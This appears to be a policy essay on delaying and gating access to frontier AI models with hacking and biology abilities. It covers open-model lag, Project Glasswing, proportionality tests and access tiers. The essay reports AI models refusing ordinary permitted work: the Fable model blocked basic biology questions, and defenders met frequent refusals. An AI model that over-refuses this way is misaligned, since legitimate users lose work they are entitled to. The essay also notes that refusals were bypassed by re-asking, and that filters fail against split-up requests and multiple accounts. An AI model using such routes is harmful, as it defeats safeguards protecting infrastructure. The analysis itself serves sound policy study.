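The true gap may be longer than most of these figures. Open models tend to do worse on tests their developers could not see in advance. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Epoch AI adds that leading companies don't always release their best models, so comparing released models misses part of their lead. However, AISI did not tune its set-up to get the most out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

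For hacking, it is reasonable to plan on a restriction working for about half a year, but that figure is an average over many skills. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2, CAISI still judged it significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models. The particular ability an authority is worried about might take much longer to spread, or might already be available.

Open models are also cheap to use. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5, while DeepSeek V4-Pro would have cost $0.28 at its developer's advertised price. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

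### What attackers were using in November 2026

The attacks behind the NCSC's "marked rise" relied on cheap open models and resold access. Artex was the hacking framework that attracted the most attention. Martin writes that attackers reportedly used it to compromise the European Commission. The FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

The NCSC also found the frameworks noisy and so easy to detect, and believed that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Defenders could therefore still do useful work after attackers had got the capability.

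Uren is more pessimistic, arguing that the spread of open models makes keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He wants governments to prepare for everyone having a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. His forecast is probably right in the long term, but a six-month delay could still be useful. Uren wrote in June that attackers could not yet simply tell an open model to run a fully automated campaign.

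### What defenders can finish in the time

Suppose a new model can find a certain class of software flaw, and a restriction keeps this capability from attackers until open models catch up. Defenders have access from the start and fix half of the remaining flaws every two months, so the share still open after *t* months is (1/2)^(*t*/2). If open models take eight months to catch up, about 6% of the flaws remain when attackers get the capability. If they take four months, 25% remain, four times as many.

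The result depends on how quickly defenders work. If they needed six months to fix half the flaws, 40% would remain after eight months and 63% after four.

Very short delays achieve little in this example, because the invented defenders could fix only about 15% of the flaws in two weeks. In August 2026 Z.ai announced a delay of that length for the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that the company had vetted security partners evaluate the model during the delay, then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and change them. The delay may have been more useful for letting Z.ai's partners find out what was about to be released.

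Defenders have been finding and fixing flaws quickly. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, patched more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in a single month. But a fix protects people only once they have installed it, and until then attackers can study it to find the flaw. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had taken security fixes for six Firefox releases that were public but had not yet reached users, and turned them into working attacks at roughly $1,000 each.

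So the two months in the example have to cover the whole process, including installation. That may be realistic for a browser that updates itself, but not for a hospital that has to test every change on equipment that patients depend on. A critic of open release points out in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

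Some countermeasures give no protection until they are complete. Suppose, again hypothetically, that a country needs two years to build a plant that can quickly produce vaccines against a new virus. If work starts when the frontier model appears, a four-month lag leaves the country exposed for 20 months and an eight-month lag leaves it exposed for 16, so doubling the lag shortens the exposure by only a fifth. Starting earlier would help much more. If the country had forecast the capability and begun building 16 months before the model appeared, the plant would open just as the eight-month lag ended.

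### When a short delay is still worth it

A small reduction in exposure can still be valuable if the harm is irreversible. Suppose that while the vaccine plant is unfinished there is a 1% chance per year of an attack that would kill a million people. Reducing the exposure from 20 months to 16 lowers the total risk from about 1.7% to 1.3%, which saves roughly 3,300 lives on average. The same four months would be worth much less if the harm were a website outage that the owner could repair the next day. This argument depends heavily on the estimated probability, which nobody can estimate well for biological attacks.

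Publishing weights also cannot be undone, which is a reason for some delay when a developer expects to learn something important soon, for example from testing that is still under way.

Supporters of restriction can also point out that a delay can be repeated with each new model. If companies restrict every new frontier model for its first six months, attackers will always be using models at least six months old. This could give defenders a lasting advantage in software, since they can use each new model to fix the flaws that the next open model would find. Toner accepts that this can work to some extent in some cases, and treats it as part of adaptation.

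Renewing a restriction with each new model works less well for biology. Once an open model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, restricting the next model does not remove that ability, and people's immune systems aren't updated every month as software is. Even for software, the benefit depends on defenders using their head start. Martin reports that David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Renewal also keeps every legitimate user without access permanently behind, which a single delay does not.

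Supporters and critics of nonproliferation often disagree less than they seem to. Toner finds that many people who call for nonproliferation, when pressed, mean delaying open releases by a year or two to give defenders time to adapt. She supports delay for that purpose. The remaining disagreement is about whether a government should respond to the end of the delay with ever more intrusive controls or accept that the capability has spread.

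### What US officials must consider

American law already requires officials to ask whether some technology controls will work. Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers "emerging and foundational" technologies that are essential to national security. PolicyRisk's *Requirements to Identify and Control the Export of Emerging and Foundational Technologies* explains that the President must set up a standing group of agencies to identify them, using public and classified information, advice from outside committees and what the government learns from reviewing foreign investments.

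The group must consider how far foreign countries have developed the technology, how export controls might affect its development in the United States, and how well the controls would limit its spread to foreign countries. The law also requires a public comment period.

For AI models, foreign development is the most awkward of the three factors. A control on an American model's cyber abilities can do little against countries where people can already download an equivalent, and no American licence requirement can stop Z.ai, a Chinese company, from publishing its own weights. The domestic effect could also be large, since sales abroad help American companies pay for training their next models. Effectiveness depends on how long it takes for equivalents to appear elsewhere and on the other ways to get around the restriction. But the statutory test concerns spread to foreign countries, so it poorly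 fits a danger that comes partly from criminals at home.

The law's timetable is slow compared with AI development. Once the United States controls a technology, it must ask the international export-control groups it belongs to to do the same. If a group has not agreed after three years, American agencies can decide whether to keep the control unilaterally. Three years is more than five times the current open-weight lag. The Commerce Secretary must report on the results every 180 days, according to PolicyRisk, which could be long enough for an open model to match one that was at the frontier at the time of the previous report. More helpfully, an advisory committee must identify technologies that are likely to develop over the next five or ten years, the kind of forecasting Toner recommends.

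The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* notes that the 2018 Act, unlike earlier export-control laws, has no expiry date. Officials who want a control on a model to end when open models catch up will have to write that condition into the control.

### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States has tried to restrict powerful software before. In the early 1990s it treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies could generally export mass-market software only if its secret keys were no longer than 40 bits. Netscape produced a 128-bit version of its web browser for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys, few enough for a well-equipped agency to try them all, and about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many 128-bit keys.

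The controls did little to stop anyone determined to get strong encryption. Researchers had published the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

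Meanwhile, the permitted keys became easier to break. In 1995 the French computer scientist Damien Doligez broke a message protected by Netscape's 40-bit encryption in eight days, using ordinary workstations and a few larger computers. The government later allowed some exports with 56-bit keys, which take 65,536 times as long to search. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found a 56-bit key in less than three days with a machine that cost under $250,000. The government dropped most of the limits in January 2000.

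The controls would have done badly on all three factors that Congress later wrote into section 1758. Foreign developers could make the same product, American companies lost sales and had to maintain two versions, and the technology spread anyway. The controls probably did affect people who weren't trying to avoid them. For most of the decade, foreigners who used the software they were given had weak encryption, which must have made surveillance easier. The weak encryption also made them easier targets for anyone else, and the damage outlasted the policy. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites and browsers into using the old export-grade keys.

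Frontier AI is harder to reproduce than encryption was. A good programmer could write an encryption program at home from a published paper, while training a leading model takes hundreds of millions of dollars and many scarce chips. A restriction on a new model therefore has a better chance of lasting for some months. But once a comparable model's weights are public, people can copy them about as easily as they copied PGP, and the consequences may be worse. Encryption mainly protects its users, so most people were safer after the controls on it failed. If a model that can break into hospital networks spread, it would help attackers as well as the hospitals' security staff.

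## Who benefits from access, and who should get it first?

In spring 2026 Mozilla tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the code of its Firefox browser. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one release, more than ten times as many as it had found two releases earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. If Anthropic had withheld the model from everybody, most of those flaws would probably have stayed in Firefox until someone, possibly an attacker, found them another way.

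So a restriction can reduce protection as well as provide it, because defenders who can't use a capability fall behind any attacker who steals it, builds it or downloads an equivalent. Differential access is meant to avoid this by shaping who gets a capability, and when, so that defenders gain more than attackers. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published a detailed framework for this in June 2025, ten months before Mythos Preview. It complained that developers usually base access decisions on how people could misuse a capability, without checking which defenders need it and whether they could use it safely.

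### From a model to a list of users

The Institute wrote the framework mainly for developers, who work through six steps:

1. Assess the model's cyber abilities, on a scale from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). A model that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another counts as a 5.
2. Set a goal. "Fewer flaws in open-source software" leaves too many candidates for access, while "catching flaws before release" points to the people who write the software.
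3. Assess the defenders who could serve that goal, and select some.
4. Choose how open to be.
5. Plan the organisational side, such as how long the early access lasts and who gets technical help.
6. Set up identity checks, limits on what the model will do, and monitoring.

Step 4 offers three approaches, with no sharp boundaries between them. Under "promote access", the developer makes the model widely available or actively encourages defenders to adopt it. This suits weaker models, including any that open-weight models already match. Under "manage access", what users can do with the model depends on who they are. An operating system maker might get the model with almost no filters, while a small security company could use it to write an exploit that proves a flaw is real, but not to plan an attack on a named target. "Deny by default" is for models that could give a criminal gang the abilities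 of a state. Even then, the developer is supposed to look for a few defenders who can safely be given access.

The framework compares defenders on two measures. Maturity is a defender's ability to keep the tool secure and use it well. Criticality is how much other people depend on the defender. Apple and Microsoft score high on both, and the Institute calls such organisations keystone defenders. Many water and power companies are critical but not mature. Independent security researchers are often the reverse, since few people depend on them directly but they can quickly apply a new tool to software that millions run. The Institute would give the two critical groups access first and the researchers next.

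Four example schemes show how the pieces fit together.

| Scheme | Who gets access | What they do with it | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator for infrastructure security | Many start-ups and established suppliers | Build security products for power companies and similar operators | Promote |
| Dual-use authorisation | Many vetted independent researchers | Find flaws and write trial exploits, under monitoring | Manage |
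| Rapid response force | A small group of keystone defenders | Fix flaws before their software ships, and detect intruders | Manage |
| Adversarial testing as a service | Almost nobody directly | The model's operator attacks clients' systems by agreement and tells them what it found | Deny by default |

The framework gives high priority to critical organisations with weak security, but it also strongly recommends giving advanced abilities only to organisations with at least moderate security. A water company with one overworked technician would have high priority under the first rule but be excluded by the second. The Institute's solution is to give the model to the companies that protect the water company.

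### A rural hospital

About 60 million people in rural America depend on a local hospital, and the American Hospital Association (2025) warns that these hospitals lack the technology, staff and money to defend themselves well. A hospital with 40 beds, two IT staff and the only emergency room in the county would clearly be critical but not mature.

Access to Mythos would do little for this hospital. Its two technicians did not write the patient-records system or the scanners' software, and they would probably have no right to change either. If they found a flaw, they would have to wait for the manufacturer to fix it. They would also have to secure a powerful hacking tool on a network that criminals already target.

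The hospital benefits much more if the companies that write its records system and run its security monitoring have the model. But their fixes still have to reach the hospital. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos*, hospital technology chiefs describe thin or negative margins, slow purchasing, and clinical systems that they can't take offline whenever an update arrives. Some older systems will never get another patch, so the hospital has to separate them from the rest of its network, which takes money and an engineer.

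Some of the most valuable work doesn't need a frontier model. The criminals whose attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline in 2021 got in through a remote login that didn't require a second proof of identity. A cheap public model or a checklist could have caught that weakness.

The framework works fairly well in this case, because suppliers get the model and governments are asked to help operators with testing and costs. A developer that stopped at step 3 and admitted "the health sector" by giving accounts to hospitals would mostly waste those accounts.

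### Mythos Preview and the first fifty organisations

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. The company had not trained it specially for hacking, but said the general-purpose model's skill at writing and reasoning about code also made it very good at breaking code. In FFmpeg, a video program used in many other products, Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tests had hit five million times. It also built far more working attacks than earlier models. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie cite 181 usable attacks on Firefox, against two for Anthropic's previous flagship.

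Anthropic said it held the model back because nobody, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing such a model. It said it let some organisations use the model because other developers would soon have similar ones, so defenders needed to start early.

The resulting programme, Project Glasswing, looks much like the Institute's rapid response force. Its 11 named outside partners were the cloud providers Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, but Anthropic's announcement did not name them. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Once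 the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

### What they found, and how much of it they fixed

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical. Its team judged that the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

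Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Its figures show a steep drop from the number of flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical to the number that were fixed.

| Stage, as of 22 May 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated them high or critical | 6,202 |
| People had checked them | 1,752 |
| The checkers found a real flaw | 1,587 |
| The checkers agreed it was high or critical | 1,094 |
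| Anthropic had reported them to maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched them | 75 |

(The 530 include up to 175 that Anthropic passed on unchecked, because the maintainers had asked for them that way.)

In April, Schneier objected that the public was seeing only selected successes, with no figure for false alarms. The May figures partly fill that gap. About 9% of the checked reports were false, which is low for automated bug-hunting. But more than a third of those checked were either false or less serious than the model had estimated, so someone skilled has to sort the reports.

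Maintainers had fixed only 14% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported. Many reports were recent, and the usual convention gives maintainers 90 days. But Anthropic conceded that maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to slow down. Serious bugs took an average of two weeks to patch.

Companies that were fixing their own code moved much faster. Within three weeks of launching Claude Security, a scanning product that then ran on the publicly available Opus 4.7, Anthropic counted more than 2,100 patched vulnerabilities. So a weaker model led to far more fixes than a stronger one. The two counts cover different kinds of flaws, so their ratio means little, but the weaker model's users could change the code themselves, while the stronger model's findings went to volunteers.

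There is good evidence that the model helps defenders find flaws, but the evidence that it helps fix them is good mainly where the finder owns the code. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which was selling the model, and it measures flaws rather than attacks prevented, which nobody can observe directly. The closest example of a prevented crime is a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer that Mythos Preview helped one partner bank stop.

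### Who was left out

Complaints began within days. By 15 April, ICBA (2026), a trade group for American community banks, was pressing Glasswing members on their behalf. Two days later, Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reported that payment companies including Razorpay and Pine Labs wanted to test their own systems. GARP, an association of risk managers, quoted a vice chair of the US Federal Reserve as saying that banks of all sizes were worried about access. Hospital executives noticed that no health system was on the partner list.

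The makers of operational technology, the equipment that runs pumps, turbines and assembly lines, had perhaps the strongest case for early access. Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026) reports that they raised their exclusion in private meetings for weeks. Hackers backed by Iran had recently disrupted American infrastructure by attacking industrial controllers made by Rockwell Automation. Operators often can't stop such equipment to install an update, so flaws take longer to fix and the sector should, if anything, hear about them earlier than others.

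Anthropic widened the group on 2 June, admitting about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries and adding the power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware sectors. It also came closer to publishing a criterion when it estimated, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), that for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly got access too, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Tarre (2026) reported in *Nozomi joins Anthropic's Project Glasswing on OT security* that Nozomi Networks, a specialist in operational technology, joined in July.

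The 100-million criterion measures criticality, and it sensibly favours suppliers over their customers. No rural hospital could meet it, although the company that supplies its records system might. The criterion can miss a supplier whose product is used in few places but would be dangerous to lose, such as the control software for a few dozen large dams.

In August, Anthropic began offering a way to benefit from the model without using it directly. Claude Security scans now ran on Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and security companies could build it into products that hospitals and utilities already used. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a customer of such a product might receive a list of suggested patches but have no way to ask for an exploit. This is close to what the imaginary hospital needed in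 April. But a list of flaws is also useful to attackers, so the provider still has to know whose code it is scanning.

### A commercial lead for large firms

Some banks without access to Mythos asked whether JPMorgan had gained an advantage, and Citigroup was also testing the model, according to techpartner.news' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*. Axios described two months of lobbying for access and noted that selective access also let Anthropic and OpenAI make money from their strongest models.

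How much early access favors a firm over its competitors depends on who uses the code it repairs. When Microsoft fixes Windows, its competitors' computers become safer too. A bank that repairs its own payment system keeps the gain to itself, although customers of other banks are no worse off than before. Security companies are the hardest case because protection is what they sell. For some months, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks could develop their products with a model that smaller rivals couldn't get. This probably gave them a lead, though nobody has published a measurement of it.

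Tech Brew reported in May that OpenAI and the French company Mistral were offering their own alternatives to organisations that had been excluded, such as European banks. Those who waited also paid less. Mythos 5.2, the current version, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, roughly a third of the price Anthropic set for the first participants.

### Small maintainers and unusual software

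Glasswing did include, to some extent, the volunteers who maintain widely used software. The Linux Foundation was a launch partner, and Anthropic scanned the volunteers' projects without being asked. But the volunteers mostly received bug reports, and they lacked the time to deal with them. The original budget included $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million for open-source groups to spend. In August, Anthropic added a $35 million fund for securing open-source software, including patching, but it also consists of credits for using Claude. These can pay for a draft patch but not for a maintainer's time to review it.

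Schneier and Lie argue that language models do best on code that resembles their training data, so Mythos Preview was probably weakest on software that few people have seen, such as the code in medical devices, industrial controllers and regional banking systems. An attacker who knew one of those fields could supply the missing expertise and get much more out of the model than Anthropic's own engineers did. They therefore want access for academics and specialists, such as control-systems engineers, along with more published data.

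David Mussington, a former US infrastructure-security official, goes further in HSToday's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*. He writes that "Project Glasswing protects the protected" and would extend access to small utilities and regional hospitals through the federal agencies responsible for each sector. He also argues that holding back Mythos achieves little, because researchers found ten unknown flaws in Google Chrome using a mid-tier open-weight model with well-designed software around it.

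These two arguments conflict, because if free tools can already do most of the job, a small utility loses less by missing out on Mythos than Mussington suggests. It is still exposed because, as he notes, it has no security team to run any tool. His best argument for acting quickly concerns industrial control systems, where he reports that frontier models complete only 1.3 of 7 attack steps on average. Defenders there may still have time to prepare, and access should go to the engineers who know the equipment.

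### Secrecy

Glasswing's first partners signed nondisclosure agreements, which might have prevented a bank that found a flaw in a common product from warning a smaller bank that used it. Representative Josh Gottheimer asked Anthropic to reconsider, and by 18 May the company had loosened the terms. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* notes that partners could then pass findings to community and regional banks. Some sharing had already started, as Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026) had reported five days earlier that large banks were helping small ones prepare.

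Anthropic's explanation, according to Becker's Hospital Review, is that the partners had asked for confidentiality. That is plausible. There are good reasons to keep an unpatched flaw secret, but they don't justify withholding the list of participants or the grounds for choosing them. When the criteria are unpublished and applicants are lobbying, a rejected company can't tell whether it failed a security check or lacked the right connections. Even an honest selector will tend to pick organisations it already deals with, and Amazon and Google, both on the first list, sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services.

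### The case for starting small

The best argument for a short list is that every additional user is another way for the model to leak. If each organisation had a 1% chance of letting an outsider in during the first few months, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200.

Health-ISAC, which shares threat warnings among healthcare organisations, pointed to the history of Cobalt Strike, a tool for simulating intrusions that appeared in 2012. Criminals adopted it, and according to TechTarget, a joint effort made real progress against the abuse only in 2023. Mythos is easier to contain because Anthropic hosts it and can close an account. But access may not have stayed within the small group that first received it, as Digital Health Insights mentions an unauthorised group that claimed to have got into Mythos, apparently without malicious intent.

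Many people without access accepted the arrangement. Willison, an independent software developer, thought the risks were credible and called extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off".

Limiting access to the first partners was reasonable in April, but the argument for it gets weaker every week because it depends on those partners using the time to fix things and on outsiders having nothing similar. By late May, the open-source part of the programme had more findings than people could process, so more scanning there would have added little. The partners who repaired their own products had no such backlog. The obvious next members were therefore makers of industrial equipment, who also own their code and need a long time to fix it. Admitting them in May instead of June or July would have added some risk of a leak, but probably less risk than the sector already faced.

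### Why biology is different

Glasswing could work with 50 organisations because a few companies write the software that nearly everyone runs. Mozilla can fix a flaw and send the repair to millions of computers within days. Nothing similar exists in biology, where even a promising drug candidate needs years of trials.

The people who benefit are also much more scattered. A model that is good at biology might help a cancer laboratory in Leeds, a plant breeder in Nairobi and thousands of doctoral students, and nobody knows which of them will find something important, so a developer can't list the keystone defenders and serve them first. It can do this for a few specific jobs, such as designing vaccines or screening orders for synthetic DNA, but that leaves out most of the benefit.

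Anthropic now has separate verification programmes for security teams and life scientists. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* allows a rough estimate of what unverified scientists lose, since the public model, Fable 5.2, is the same model with stricter safeguards. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. The average loss looks small, but it is a poor guide because it can hide a large loss for a few scientists, such as a virologist who has half of their questions blocked. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that when the earlier Fable 5 came back in July, some users complained that it refused basic biology questions.

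Choosing who gets access first makes sense for cyber capabilities, but much less sense for most of biology, where nobody can name the main beneficiaries in advance and a few months' head start rarely produces a finished defence.

### Counting who gains and who loses

The method for calculating marginal risk also shows how much defenders lose when they are denied access. The loss is the difference between what a group could achieve with the restricted model and what it could achieve in the same period with the best alternative available to it.

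Suppose a company supplies records software to 300 hospitals. In two months it could find 40 serious flaws with the restricted model or 30 with a public one. Denying it the restricted model would therefore leave ten more flaws undiscovered. But if its engineers can fix only 25 flaws in that time, the denial does much less harm, because the company loses only the chance to pick the worst 25 from a list of 40 rather than 30. In that case, the hospitals would gain more if the company hired more engineers than if it got the model.

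An authority can do this for each group that a restriction affects, asking what the group would do with the model, how many others depend on the result, whether the group could act on what it found, what it would use instead, and whether somebody else could do the work for it. For Glasswing in April 2026, a rough version might look like this:

| Group | Cost of waiting | Best substitute |
|---|---|---|
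| Browser and operating-system makers | Very high, since billions of people run their code | Public models, which find far fewer flaws |
| Makers of industrial equipment | High, since fixes take so long | Public models and their own engineers |
| Small security companies | Lost sales, and weaker protection for their customers | Competing developers' models |
| Community banks | Moderate | Warnings from larger banks and fixes from suppliers |
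| Rural hospitals | Low, if their suppliers have access | Suppliers' fixes, which they need help to install |
| Volunteer maintainers | Low, while they have more reports than time | Other people's scans |

The entries are judgements, and someone who knows the industries better might change several. The equipment makers stand out because they had a lot to lose, could have acted on what they found, and had no supplier above them to do it instead. The hospitals' entry holds only if the companies behind their software are in the programme, so a developer that leaves hospitals out on those grounds should check that those companies are included.

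## Would a narrower gate be enough?

Most people who lose access to a restricted model never wanted to use its dangerous capabilities. Before closing a whole model, an authority should check whether a narrower restriction would stop about as many attackers. Courts in many countries apply a similar check, called the proportionality test, when a law limits people's rights or their business.

### The proportionality test

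Canada's version comes from a drugs case. Under the law at the time, a person caught with a narcotic had to prove that they weren't planning to sell it. David Oakes argued that this violated the presumption of innocence. In February 1986 the Supreme Court of Canada, in *Her Majesty the Queen v. David Edwin Oakes*, agreed and struck down the rule. The judges also explained what a government has to show before it may limit a right. Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1* lists the steps:

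1. The aim is legitimate, which in Canada means "pressing and substantial".
2. The measure is suitable, meaning that it has a rational connection to the aim.
3. The measure is necessary, meaning that it limits the right no more than the aim reasonably requires.
4. The benefits outweigh the harm.

The government has to prove all this on the balance of probabilities. Courts want scientific evidence where it exists, but they accept reason and logic where it doesn't, which would matter for AI.

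The aim of a restriction has to be specific, and it can't simply describe the restriction. "National security" would be too vague, and "keeping foreigners off the model" only repeats what the restriction does. "Preventing criminals from using the model to attack hospitals" would be better.

Suitability is easy to show, because the government needs only a reasonable belief that the measure may help. A control on a hosted model could pass this test even if an open-weight equivalent is six months away.

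Most of the difficult questions are about necessity. A government doesn't have to accept a less effective alternative, but the alternative doesn't have to work exactly as well either. The government must show that nothing less restrictive would achieve the aim "in a real and substantial manner", and it should give evidence for why it rejected the milder options.

Judges fully consider how badly the measure hurts people only at the last step. As Simon Fraser University summarises it, the more severe the harm, the more important the aim has to be. This step rarely decides a case alone. The Canadian department lists only one Supreme Court case in which a measure passed the first three steps and failed the fourth.

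European Union law has a similar test. In the Fedesa case, about a ban on certain hormones in livestock farming, the European Court of Justice held that a ban on an economic activity must be appropriate and necessary (*Judgment of the Court of Justice*, 1990). Where several measures would work, the authorities must choose the least onerous, and its disadvantages must not be disproportionate to the aim. The court still upheld the hormone ban because lawmakers were allowed wide discretion in farm policy. The principle also covers measures short of a ban. *Principle of Proportionality*, in the Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law, cites a 1989 judgment that applied it to financial charges, and Rosanò quotes the EU treaty article that limits all Union action to what is necessary.

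American export law contains no such test, so an official who wants to control a model doesn't have to prove to a judge that a milder control would fail. The nearest equivalent is a statement of policy in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that the United States should use export controls only after fully considering the effect on its economy, and "only to the extent necessary" for its security and foreign policy. The section 1758 factors, such as whether a control would work, resemble the suitability step. But the Act exempts most decisions under it from the ordinary rules for challenging an agency in court, so companies have little power to enforce the policy. American constitutional law comes closer when the government restricts speech because of its content, since the government must then use the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest. That would help an AI company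 only if a court treated the control on its model as a restriction on speech.

These tests bind governments, so OpenAI can disable a function of its own product without proving anything to a court. The four steps are still a good checklist for a company, which usually has more ways to restrict access than a government does.

### The available gates, from narrow to broad

The narrowest gate blocks a single request and leaves everything else open, so the provider needs a way to recognise harmful requests. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI uses a fast classifier to pick out conversations about hacking or dangerous biology, then a slower reasoning model to judge them and block answers that break its rules. In some high-risk uses, another classifier monitors the model's internal activity and pauses an answer while the system checks it. Request filters fail when an attacker splits a job into steps that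 look innocent, and they also block some harmless requests. SecureBio, an outside evaluator, found that Astra's safeguards refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought they should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But they allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%.

A provider can instead block a whole function, such as writing working exploits, for everyone, whatever their reason, so that it doesn't have to guess users' intentions. This works if the function is reasonably separate from the useful ones around it, but in security it often isn't. For example, a criminal could take a permitted bug report from one model and ask another to write the exploit. Blocking a function also hurts every professional who needs it.

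Verified exemptions reduce that drawback by restoring the function to people who pass a check. The provider has to establish who they are and what they do, then monitor how they use the access. The gate fails if someone steals a verified account, if an approved employee is dishonest, or if an honest tester goes beyond the systems they have permission to test. It can also turn away good researchers who have no employer to vouch for them.

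Limits on requests or computing apply to everyone, but most people never reach them. They work when harmful use takes much more computing than ordinary use. In OpenAI's expert-led tests, Astra used up to 64 subagents (copies of the model working in parallel) and needed 29 hours to build its first working attack on a browser, then another 12 to adapt it to the official release. A limit of a few agent-hours a day would have made this very slow without affecting someone using the model to plan a holiday. But the fastest successful attack on AISI's Zero Energy network cost only about $50, and a company that scans all its own code can easily spend more than that. A limit low enough to stop that attack would also stop the company's scan. The attacker could also get around the limit by opening more accounts.

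Delayed release temporarily withholds a model from everyone. It helps only if the developer has a use for the time, and it fails if a competitor releases an equivalent model first. In August 2026, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested the safeguards.

Nationality and country bans restrict people by passport or location instead of by what they do with the model. They make most sense when the threat is a foreign government, but they require the provider to know each user's citizenship or location, and a billing address is weak evidence of citizenship. They miss domestic criminals and foreigners using borrowed identities. They also take tools away from security teams in friendly countries, as happened when the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. A ban on a few countries is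 much narrower than a ban on all foreigners. OpenAI, for example, is restricting Astra's availability in high-risk jurisdictions and to high-risk entities.

Withdrawing the model is the broadest gate and the simplest, since the provider only has to switch it off. Withdrawal also prevents anyone from jailbreaking the model, but it still fails if attackers can get an equivalent elsewhere.

The order is only approximate. A low computing limit might hurt a security company more than a ban on three countries it doesn't sell to. Providers can also combine gates, or set them differently for different accounts. OpenAI trained Astra with a second, stricter set of refusals and switches it on for accounts it considers risky. Those accounts lose help with most dual-use security work, but other users don't notice.

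### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI's programme for security professionals, Trusted Access for Cyber, shows how verified exemptions work. In May 2026 it had three levels: the ordinary GPT-5.5, the same model with fewer refusals for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the difference with a request for a working exploit for a published flaw in React Server Components, which many websites use. The ordinary model refused and offered to write a tool that checks for vulnerable versions. For a verified defender, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on, but refused a further request to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack tool and tested it on a local server.

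Many defenders still met frequent refusals from the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In August, OpenAI reorganised the programme as Daybreak, with two levels above the standard one. At the end of November 2026, the levels worked as follows.

| Level | Who can get it | What changes | Intended work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary users | Nothing | Code review, patching, threat modelling |
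| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on models up to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Malware analysis, incident response, checking that patches work |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals on newer models too, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, plus the specialised GPT-5.6 Cyber | Penetration testing, exploit development, vulnerability research |

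Users of GPT-6 Cyber, a newer specialised model, need a separate approval in addition to Red. Organisations that use it through OpenAI's API must also send their requests from approved internet addresses.

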